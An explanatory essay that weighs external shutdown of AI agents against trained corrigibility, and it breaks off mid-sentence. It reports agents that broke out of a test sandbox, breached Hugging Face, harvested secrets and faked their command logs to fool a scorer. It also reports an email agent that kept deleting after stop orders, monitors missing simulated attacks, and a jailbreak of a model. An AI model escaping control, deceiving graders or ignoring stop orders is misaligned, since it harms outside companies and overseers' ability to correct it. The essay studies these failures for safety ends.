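# Can external shutdown of AI agents replace trained corrigibility?

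## What an external stop and a corrigible agent are

An AI agent is a model, nowadays almost always a large language model, connected to tools that turn its outputs into actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and has the right to stop it. Operators may want to do so for ordinary reasons, such as when the agent misreads its task, runs up a bill or starts deleting the wrong files. They can stop it from outside, without the model's cooperation, by ending its program, revoking its passwords or cutting off its computing power. They can also tell the agent to stop, but that works only if the model is disposed to accept correction and shutdown. Researchers call this disposition corrigibility, and developers try to instill it by training. This raises the question of whether operators who can stop an agent from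 outside also need it to be corrigible.

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a code repository and a cloud account, through which it can rent computers over the internet, and asks it to speed up a slow set of tests. Twenty minutes later the agent has started six servers and is about to delete a database that looks like a leftover copy. The developer can type "stop" into the chat window or kill the agent's process on their laptop. When all goes well, both have the same result, but they work in quite different ways.

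### The model and the program that runs it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or rent a server by itself, so an ordinary piece of software, the agent program, does this for it. The program sends the model the conversation so far and reads the output. If the output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request using credentials that it holds (passwords and digital keys that open an account or a service), adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. This loop runs until the model produces an output with no request, or until something ends the program.

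Perez (2026) explains the distinction with an email in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies provide for halting machines. A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", and the message goes out only if the program that holds the mail account sends it. The same holds for output that resists a shutdown. If the coding agent's model writes a command to disable the script meant to shut the agent down, the command takes effect only when the program executes it, and a program that does so is working as its designers intended.

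Because the program is conventional software, the operator always has a point at which to stop it. Revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will work whatever the model produces. But a program with broad permissions will carry out damaging commands as well as useful ones. According to Perez, whether anyone can halt the system therefore depends on what the model produces, what the program has permission to do and who controls those permissions. He also points out that "the program" is usually several programs: one that drives the model, connectors that call the tools, and the services at the other end.

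When a developer types "stop", the program passes the word to the model as more conversation text, and the agent halts if the model's next output contains no further tool request. Killing the process halts the agent without involving the model. Users may not know which of the two they are doing, since a stop button beside a chat window can act on the program, while a typed message acts through the model.

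### Managed infrastructure, external stops and reach

Managed infrastructure means the computers, accounts and network connections that the operator controls and can switch off. An external stop is any means of halting an agent that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as killing the process or suspending the cloud account. The reach of an external stop is the share of the agent's running processes and continuing effects that it can end.

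Suppose the coding agent has started its six servers, set up a nightly job in the same cloud account and opened a paid subscription with an outside testing service under a new login. Counting the agent program itself, nine things are active. Killing the process on the laptop stops only the agent program. Suspending the cloud account also stops the servers and the nightly job, which leaves the subscription. Because the subscription is outside managed infrastructure, the developer has to discover it and ask the testing service to cancel it. This count is crude, since an idle server counts the same as a job that emails customers every night. Perez treats the general problem as the mark of agentic AI, in which many parties share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

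*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal model that separates an agent's decision to obey a shutdown request from whether it shuts down. The model is a causal chain, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. D₁ is what the agent does before anyone tries to stop it, and H is the human's request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". D₂ is the agent's decision whether to obey. S records whether the agent and any subagents (further agents it has started) have shut down, with S = 0 meaning that all of them have. U is the value of the outcome to the human. The model separates D₂ from S because a human command may shut the agent down directly and override D₂, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot, and because an agent may decide to obey but still fail to shut down if it created subagents at D₁ that do not comply.

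An external stop is a route from H to S that bypasses D₂, the agent's decision to obey. D₁ stays in the chain, so what an agent has already started helps determine how much any later stop can halt.

### What corrigibility asks for

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a goal-directed agent would by default have an incentive to resist. They list four conditions as a minimum. A corrigible agent

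1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least reports the breakage;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

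For the coding agent, the second condition rules out reporting a clean test run to avoid an interruption. Under the third, it tells the developer that the spending alert on the cloud account no longer works. Under the fourth, any helper agents it starts on the six servers also stop on request.

Shutdown compliance, which means stopping when an authorized request arrives, is much narrower. It covers only part of the first condition, which also requires the agent to accept being altered. An agent could stop promptly at every request and still have written its reports so that few requests were made. Stopping for someone without authority doesn't count as shutdown compliance. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

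Much of the literature deals with shutdown alone, usually on purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four conditions and then discusses only the first and issues close to it. Soares and colleagues described shutdown as "a brute form of correction" and studied it as a small model of the larger problem, without expecting real agents to have literal buttons. For that model they wrote a separate list of five requirements on an agent's goals, which readers easily confuse with the four conditions. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases the five as the definition of corrigibility. The five requirements are that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.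 They don't include repairing broken safety measures or any general ban on deception.

How far compliance falls short of corrigibility depends on what counts as stopping. Carey and Everitt define obedience strictly, as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, which means that if someone sets the request to "shut down", the agent and all its subagents shut down with certainty. To meet this standard, an agent must make sure that the instruction reaches it and that its subagents shut down too, so Carey and Everitt count it as satisfying the first, third and fourth conditions for the purpose of shutdown. A test that checks only whether the agent's own process ended applies a much weaker standard.

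The requirement not to manipulate people is harder to reduce to obedience. Carey and Everitt also require that the agent leave the human in a position to request shutdown whenever it is needed, and that shutting down never do net harm. They find that this still leaves a gap. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a well-informed human would have no reason to stop it, since the good outweighs the bad. They attribute part of the difference between their definition and the 2015 condition to intentions. The 2015 condition forbids attempts to deceive, whereas their definition covers only behavior and consequences, which makes it easier to test because nobody has to inspect the inside of the model.

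### An older form of the question

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods for controlling a machine far more intelligent than people into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reproduces his summary. Capability control consists of boxing (confining the system to approved channels), incentives, stunting (limiting its faculties) and tripwires, which test the system and shut it down on signs of dangerous activity. Motivation selection includes writing goals or rules directly into the system and "domesticity", which means giving it only modest ambitions.

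An external stop resembles a tripwire, with the operator's judgment often replacing the automatic test. Corrigibility belongs on the motivational side, though the summary has no entry under that name. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) still uses this division and places systems that let humans shut them down under motivational control. Conitzer's own proposal combines the two kinds of control. He would give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and hold it in a deliberately weak enclosure with the off switch just outside, so that a system capable enough to break out would turn itself off.

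"Capability control" is a slightly awkward name for revoking a coding agent's credentials, because the model remains as capable as before. *Option control*, a later essay, refers instead to an agent's options, which depend on its environment as well as its capabilities. An external stop limits those options by changing the environment.

In a review of Bostrom's book, the science writer Brian Clegg doubted that Bostrom had thought enough about pulling the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". The review is excerpted in *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same group, summarizes Bostrom's view that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. According to *Superintelligence 14*, he thought it useful to ask which set of methods suits a given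 situation, rather than treating the two approaches as rivals.

Soares and colleagues were more critical of restraint. They wrote that if a toaster design burns the bread, the fix should not be a cooling element that fights the heating coil. They thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since it would keep searching for a way around its limits and might find one its designers had missed. This is a good argument against relying on restraint to make up for bad aims, but a weaker one against having restraint at all, since even a well-designed toaster runs on a circuit with a breaker.

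### Three readings of "substitute"

The question of whether an external stop can substitute for corrigibility combines three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Whether an external stop is enough for the agents that companies run now is largely an empirical question about their permissions, their reach and how quickly operators notice trouble. Soares and colleagues granted in 2015 that one could simply stop a contemporary system and modify it at will, but few systems of that time held credentials for outside services. That has changed. In a July 2026 case that Perez describes, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it with external measures, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, which operated the agents,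 did not establish that they were its own until four days later.

Researchers disagree about whether an external stop would be enough for much more capable agents. Their arguments draw on theory, including the off-switch game, a small formal model in which a machine can disable its own switch. Soares and colleagues expected that sufficiently capable systems, especially ones that had built subsystems or heavily modified themselves, might be very difficult to correct without their cooperation. The natural objection to fears of an AI catastrophe is that people could shut misbehaving agents down. The usual reply is that shutdown would be difficult, but Thorstad argues that this reply needs substantial further assumptions and evidence about what such agents would aim at.

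Whether an external stop does everything that corrigibility does depends much less on forecasts. With a perfect external stop, instant and with complete reach, the operator could turn off the agent and everything it started, then retrain or replace the model. That would achieve most of what the first and fourth conditions are for, but it would not make the agent honest. The operator decides whether to use the stop partly based on what the agent reports, and a developer who reads that all the tests pass has no reason to use it. Stopping the agent is also too crude when the operator only wants to correct it. The developer with the six servers probably wants the agent to leave the database alone and continue with the tests.

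## How an external stop works and where it fails

To stop an agent from outside, someone has to notice a problem, find out whose agent is causing it, decide to stop it and issue a command that halts every process the agent is running. The operator then confirms that everything has halted and deals with whatever the agent left unfinished. A developer who sees their own coding agent about to delete a database can do most of this in a few seconds, because they are already watching and have a terminal open. It is harder when nobody is watching or when the agent is one of thousands.

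OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident strained every one of these steps. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The three work for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

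| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent posting on an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
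| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
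| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 23 | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of research models involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

### Noticing the problem and finding its source

To notice a problem, an operator needs a record of what the agent does and a person or program that can recognize trouble in it. OpenAI already ran monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, on many training runs and most internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the incident. The company's ordinary security tools did raise alerts, but the one on July 19 concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI learned of the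 break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face used language models to sift its security logs and found the intrusion by correlating several signals. It reports that the agents moved through several of its internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Detection can come long after an agent acts. In June 2026, AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program, but this came to light only in August. A stop at that point could prevent further access but could not undo the access that had already happened.

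Monitors also miss problems in the activity they check. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes 40 simulated attacks that people designed to test Anthropic's automated monitoring. In ten trials, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. It probably catches ordinary mistakes, such as a runaway bill, at a much higher rate.

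Identifying who runs an agent requires something that ties its actions to an operator, such as an account name or a network address. Agents that work through other people's accounts break this link. Hugging Face could still evict the agents, because it controlled the systems they had entered, but only OpenAI could end their programs. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events. It had to use an open-weight model on its own computers, because the safeguards on commercial models did not distinguish incident responders from attackers and blocked the work. The analysis produced a timeline and a list of the credentials the agents had touched, but Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven them or who ran it.

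On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face again, it told them that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution therefore came seven days after the break-in ended and four days after the public disclosure. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When OpenAI came forward on July 21, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

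A wrong guess during those days could also have caused harm. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the same events would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

### Deciding and giving the order

A decision to stop needs someone with the authority to make it, enough evidence to act on, and a willingness to accept the consequences of a false alarm. On June 27 OpenAI's responders had most of what they needed. They had linked the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and knew that the agents were using an internal service both to pass messages and to move through the network. OpenAI could have ended the run, but the run continued. A team had also seen the message board in use in late May, but its existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw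 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI now considers that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

The June decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Stopping a large evaluation wastes work, and the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research environment, where agents were supposed to attack software.

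People can fail to decide to stop a machine even when the danger is plain and the switch is within reach. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The button worked and the hazard took no expertise to recognize, whereas an operator looking at logs from thousands of agents has a much harder judgment to make.

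Issuing the stop command requires a switch with the right scope. If the scope is too narrow, the responder has to find and stop agents one at a time, and if it is too broad, the switch also stops work that nobody wanted to stop. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all its users because it could not separate out the foreign nationals covered by a government order. Some vendors now sell switches that work at several levels. A product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

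In July OpenAI seems to have had no way to halt only a chosen group of evaluations. It is now building tools that identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. On July 19 its responders made their first halt five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained control of the machine hosting their container. By the next day OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut off most of the research environment's outgoing network traffic, which also stopped much legitimate work.

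### Halting, confirming and cleaning up

An operator can halt an agent completely only if it can reach everything the agent runs on. The published accounts contain no sign that the agents' own computation ever left OpenAI's servers, though OpenAI does not address the question directly. The runs that its responders stopped were on its own systems, and its report describes no copy of a model running elsewhere.

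Code that the agents wrote did run elsewhere, on Hugging Face's servers and in a container (a walled-off software environment) belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had ended all its runs on the evening of July 11, the script would have received no more instructions, but it would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. The operator would be much worse off if the model itself were running on outside machines, where it could keep choosing new actions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, treats a lasting covert deployment of agents inside an AI company as something that has not happened yet, though she expects agents to be capable of it within about six months.

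OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack subsided partly because Hugging Face fixed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials, and partly because the agents ran out of time. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of July 12 many of the runs had ended, including those of every coordinator they could identify. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, a week before OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym. Evaluations with a limited budget end whether or not anyone notices a problem, but an agent that a company keeps running all year has no such limit unless the operator sets one.

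To confirm that a shutdown worked, operators need a list of what was running, from a source the agent could not have altered. OpenAI's list was incomplete. Its staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down everything involving the family of research models, but on July 29, ten days after the first alert, they found another version still running with little traffic.

An agent's own records are a poor way to confirm that it has stopped. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Every case was a small test in which the agent was trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either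 way, an operator who wants to know whether an agent has stopped should check the machines, network traffic and account activity rather than rely on the transcript.

Unfinished effects are anything that continues or can restart after the processes end. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 software repositories that had served as message boards. Some effects could not be undone, since the agents had already downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues describe triggers that agents set up to send information back to the others after their own runs had finished.

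Incomplete cleanup can undo a stop. On July 5 OpenAI shut down the compromised internal service, revoked credentials, and then rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. It resumed evaluations two days later, and by July 8 agents had found a new way onto the internet and started a new board. One reason may be that the models had not changed. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the board had received training during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access existed. On July 19, agents driven by a different research model came across keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

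### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much each step can matter. Suppose that an operator notices 90% of the problems that call for a stop. When it notices one, it identifies the agent and decides to stop it in time in 95% of cases. When it decides in time, the command halts the agent completely in 99% of cases. The probability that the stop succeeds is the product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(decide in time | notice) × P(complete halt | notice and decide) = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.846

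The vertical bar means "given that", so each figure applies only to the cases that got through the steps before it. Out of 1,000 problems, the operator misses 100, decides too late in 45 and fails to fully halt the agent in 8 or 9. The stop succeeds in about 85% of cases.

With the other figures unchanged, a perfect switch would raise this only to 85.5%, while perfect decisions would raise it to 89% and perfect detection to 94%. An operator in this position should spend any additional money on monitoring first, even though a better switch might be easier to buy and demonstrate.

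The three figures are made up, and the conclusion depends on them. If detection were 50%, the share of simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring caught, the stop would succeed 47% of the time, and a perfect switch would add half a percentage point. But if detection stayed at its original rate and the command halted everything in only 60% of cases, because the agent had opened accounts with outside services, success would fall to 51%. The switch would then be the weakest step, and perfecting it would raise success to 85.5%. So the weak steps come before the switch for agents that stay within managed infrastructure, which is the condition behind the 99% figure.

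The calculation also leaves out time. An operator who notices a problem late has less time to decide, so a slow monitor lowers the figure for decisions as well as the one for detection. An operator who tested detection, decisions and halting in separate drills, each with plenty of warning, could not expect the product of the results to hold in a real emergency.

### OpenAI's revised procedure

Since the incident, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The monitors feed a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the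 alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully autonomous.

Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. On June 27 the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. After a severe alert today, they would have to show that nothing was wrong to keep the run going, and they could not have shown that in June because something was wrong. It is less clear whether the June alert would have counted as severe. OpenAI's example of a severe alert is the violation of a critical security boundary, and in June the tool had flagged agents scanning the internal network.

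The rule speeds up the decision, but responders still have to know what to pause. If it had applied on July 19, they would have had to act by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the alert pointed to unusual use of internal accounts, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. Without that connection, they would have paused either far too much or the wrong thing.

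These agents can also do a lot in half an hour. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on July 11. At that day's average rate, the agents would take about 160 actions while a responder spent half an hour deciding. This speed is the main argument for automatic shutdown. The argument against it is that frequent false alarms would halt valuable work, and staff might then raise the threshold until the system rarely fired.

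OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after adjusting its review methods to catch the kinds of behavior that occurred in this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would do on new kinds of behavior.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

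One well-documented incident cannot show how often stops fail. Perez tried to measure this using some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident, following a protocol he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system.

Where a stop was possible but absent, the analysis found that the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity. The worked example gave the switch a 99% chance of working, which is too high for many real agents if their operators often have no way to halt them. However, Perez's summary of the results lists only missing authority and missing capacity. It doesn't separately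 count cases in which someone had both but noticed too late or decided not to act, so June 27 would be hard to place in either group.

The 80% doesn't measure how often external stops fail, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the cases in which someone stopped an agent before it did harm, and those may be the most common kind of stop. The collection also includes many systems that aren't agents, for which stopping may mean withdrawing a product or taking down an image.

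Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. Fixing the protocol beforehand prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of either one. But agreement between them doesn't prove that both are right. They may have learned similar habits from similar text, and both read the same incident reports, which may not mention a stop that took place quietly. Deciding whether anyone could have stopped a system also means judging something that didn't happen, which depends more on the coder's assumptions than identifying the date of an incident does.

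Wijk and colleagues had a related problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts from the July incident. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Perez's coding may well be more reliable, because sorting short incident reports into fixed categories is easier than interpreting transcripts of millions of tokens. The broad finding that most recorded harms ended without a stop would hold despite a fair number of coding errors. The split between missing authority and missing capacity depends on finer judgments, so human coders should check a sample of it before anyone bases policy on the proportions.

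## The case that external stops are enough for current agents

OpenAI's trouble in July 2026 lay mostly in noticing and deciding. Once its responders ended an ExploitGym run, that run was over, whatever the model would have produced next. People who think external stops are enough for current agents build on this fact. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent acts only through programs and credentials that some person or organization holds.
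2. The holder can end those programs and revoke those credentials without the model's agreement.
3. Current agents seldom keep running anywhere else afterward.

If all three are true, people can stop current agents whether or not the agents are corrigible. That does not mean people will notice a problem and act in time.

Even if every program has someone who can stop it, the same person may not be able to stop them all, as the coding agent's outside subscription showed. Perez writes that in agentic systems generally, the model's developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure provider can each stop only part of the system. This problem doesn't arise for an agent that stays within one operator's managed infrastructure.

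This case depends on the premise that agents seldom keep running elsewhere. The evidence so far mostly supports that premise, but it may not stay true. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently kept their own computation on OpenAI's servers. Tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines give some idea of how long this will remain typical.

### Why advocates don't want to rely on the model

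The first two premises come from Perez, who also gives a reason to prefer external stops. He writes that an operator's instruction to stop, however firmly worded, is "only another consideration the model weighs", and concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. But he doesn't think such controls are enough for agents spread across many services, and he wants the law to prepare for stops that fail.

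Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) go further in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, which describes software made by their company, ARYA Labs. A separate program must approve each consequential action before the agent can take it. The agent cannot act if it loses contact with this program, and it will not start if the program is missing. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that most existing safeguards run inside the agent's own process, where a capable agent could rewrite or skip them. They say their design supplies "corrigibility as a property of deployment", which holds whatever the agent's incentives are. This stretches the meaning of corrigibility, since a program that blocks actions cannot make an agent honest or lead it to report a broken alarm. They also present the design as a complement to training.

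The company tested its software with an adversary built to escape from it, which drove an autonomous system to attempt 1,000 changes to itself. The software refused all 704 attempts to change the safety-critical core. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused all of a further 300 changes. The company also built the system that the software governed, which was a deterministic program rather than a language model with a web browser and an email account. The results are good evidence that the software works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would contain a capable model. The design also assumes that the agent's host machine is trustworthy, and OpenAI's agents took control of theirs on July 19.

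Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, makes the case most directly. He points out that a new model version, a reworded system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a changed setting can silently alter whether an agent complies with a shutdown instruction. Shutting down the environment in which the agent runs avoids this problem. Waxell sells controls of this kind, so Kelly has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning is sound. A stop that relies on the model is subject to every flaw in the model's training, and those flaws may change with each update. A developer who gives a coding agent a new model has to check again whether it stops when told, but can still kill its process with the same command.

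Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this difference in February 2026. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in one inbox, but to wait for her approval before acting. It started deleting emails without that approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can still process it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

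The lost instruction may explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it kept deleting after it was told twice to stop. Compaction is part of how an agent handles its conversation, so a typed instruction can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's values.

The argument for external stops requires only that an operator cannot be sure an agent will stop when told. Some advocates claim more. Stephen Bigelow, an editor at TechTarget, reasons that an agent will see anything that prevents its operation as suboptimal, and so will ignore a kill switch whenever it can. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger is a counterexample.

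### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much larger test of whether whoever controls an AI system can cut it off came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told the US government.

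Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying and failing to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it cut off everyone.

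Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, timed the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. At 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic's leaders spent some of that day talking with the administration, so the technical work may have taken much less time.

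Anthropic also had to go through at least one outside host, Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider that offers Anthropic's models to its own customers. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, which cites Reuters.

After the government approved it on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return the next day, and later on the cloud platforms. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that global access was back. Most users had been without the model for a little over 18 days.

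The episode is strong evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) calls the effect "a global kill switch". The withdrawal worked because users send requests to a hosted model over the internet and never receive the model itself.

The episode is much weaker evidence about agents that resist, since Fable 5 was not resisting. The government was worried about what users could get from it. Anthropic also did not have to track down unfinished work abroad to comply with the order, which concerned access to the models.

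Withdrawing a model also doesn't necessarily stop the agents that use it. Many customers had built Anthropic's models into software on their own computers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to review what their software does when a model is unavailable. Anthropic's other models stayed online that night, so an agent program that switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would have carried on with its task. Stopping a particular agent was still up to the customer who ran it.

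### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled customers' access to them, directly or through its cloud partners. Other developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. As Rozenshtein notes, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. If the government had sent its June order to one of these developers, the developer could have taken down the download page but could not have shut down the copies people already had.

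Hugging Face benefited from this in July, since no outside company could cut off the open-weight model it used to analyze the attack.

Each downloaded copy of a model still runs on somebody's machine, and whoever runs the copy holds the agent's programs. A business that runs a downloaded model in its own data center can stop its agents at least as easily as one that rents a hosted model, because it needs no help from the model's developer. Downloadable weights therefore don't weaken the case for external stops when an operator wants to stop its own agent. But they remove the single point at which a developer or a government could stop every copy at once. Either would have to find the holders one by one, and some holders may be running the model to do harm.

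Trained corrigibility would not fill this gap very well, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove dispositions its developer gave it.

An outsider under attack from such an agent can cut it off from their own systems, as Hugging Face did. They can also try to influence the agent through what it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) presents KillBench, a benchmark for testing text that defenders place in web pages or tool outputs to make a malicious agent halt. The paper calls this an external kill switch because it needs no access to the agent. But the text works only if the attacker's model cooperates, and the paper identifies corrigibility as the property the text must bring about.

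### The cost of stopping

An owner may have a working switch but find it too disruptive to use. Perez cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who warns that shutting down an agent may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings. In June, US customers lost access to Fable 5, as did the foreign nationals whom the order covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. An owner who expects such disruption has a reason to wait for better evidence before shutting an agent down, and may wait too long.

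Anthropic did decline to pull Fable 5 when officials first asked. The cost may have influenced the decision, but the company also thought the evidence was weak. It later reported that every model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the one working exploit the Amazon researchers had obtained.

Perez describes a similar worry at Washington's transit authority, which at first did not publicize the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

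The usual reply to this objection is to make stops less drastic. Escalators have a "glide stop" for non-emergencies, which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. TechTarget describes similar measures for AI agents. A session quarantine suspends one thread of work, which can resume once someone has fixed the problem. A circuit breaker halts only the malfunctioning part when it crosses a set limit, such as a spending cap.

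A simple calculation shows why the size of a stop matters. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

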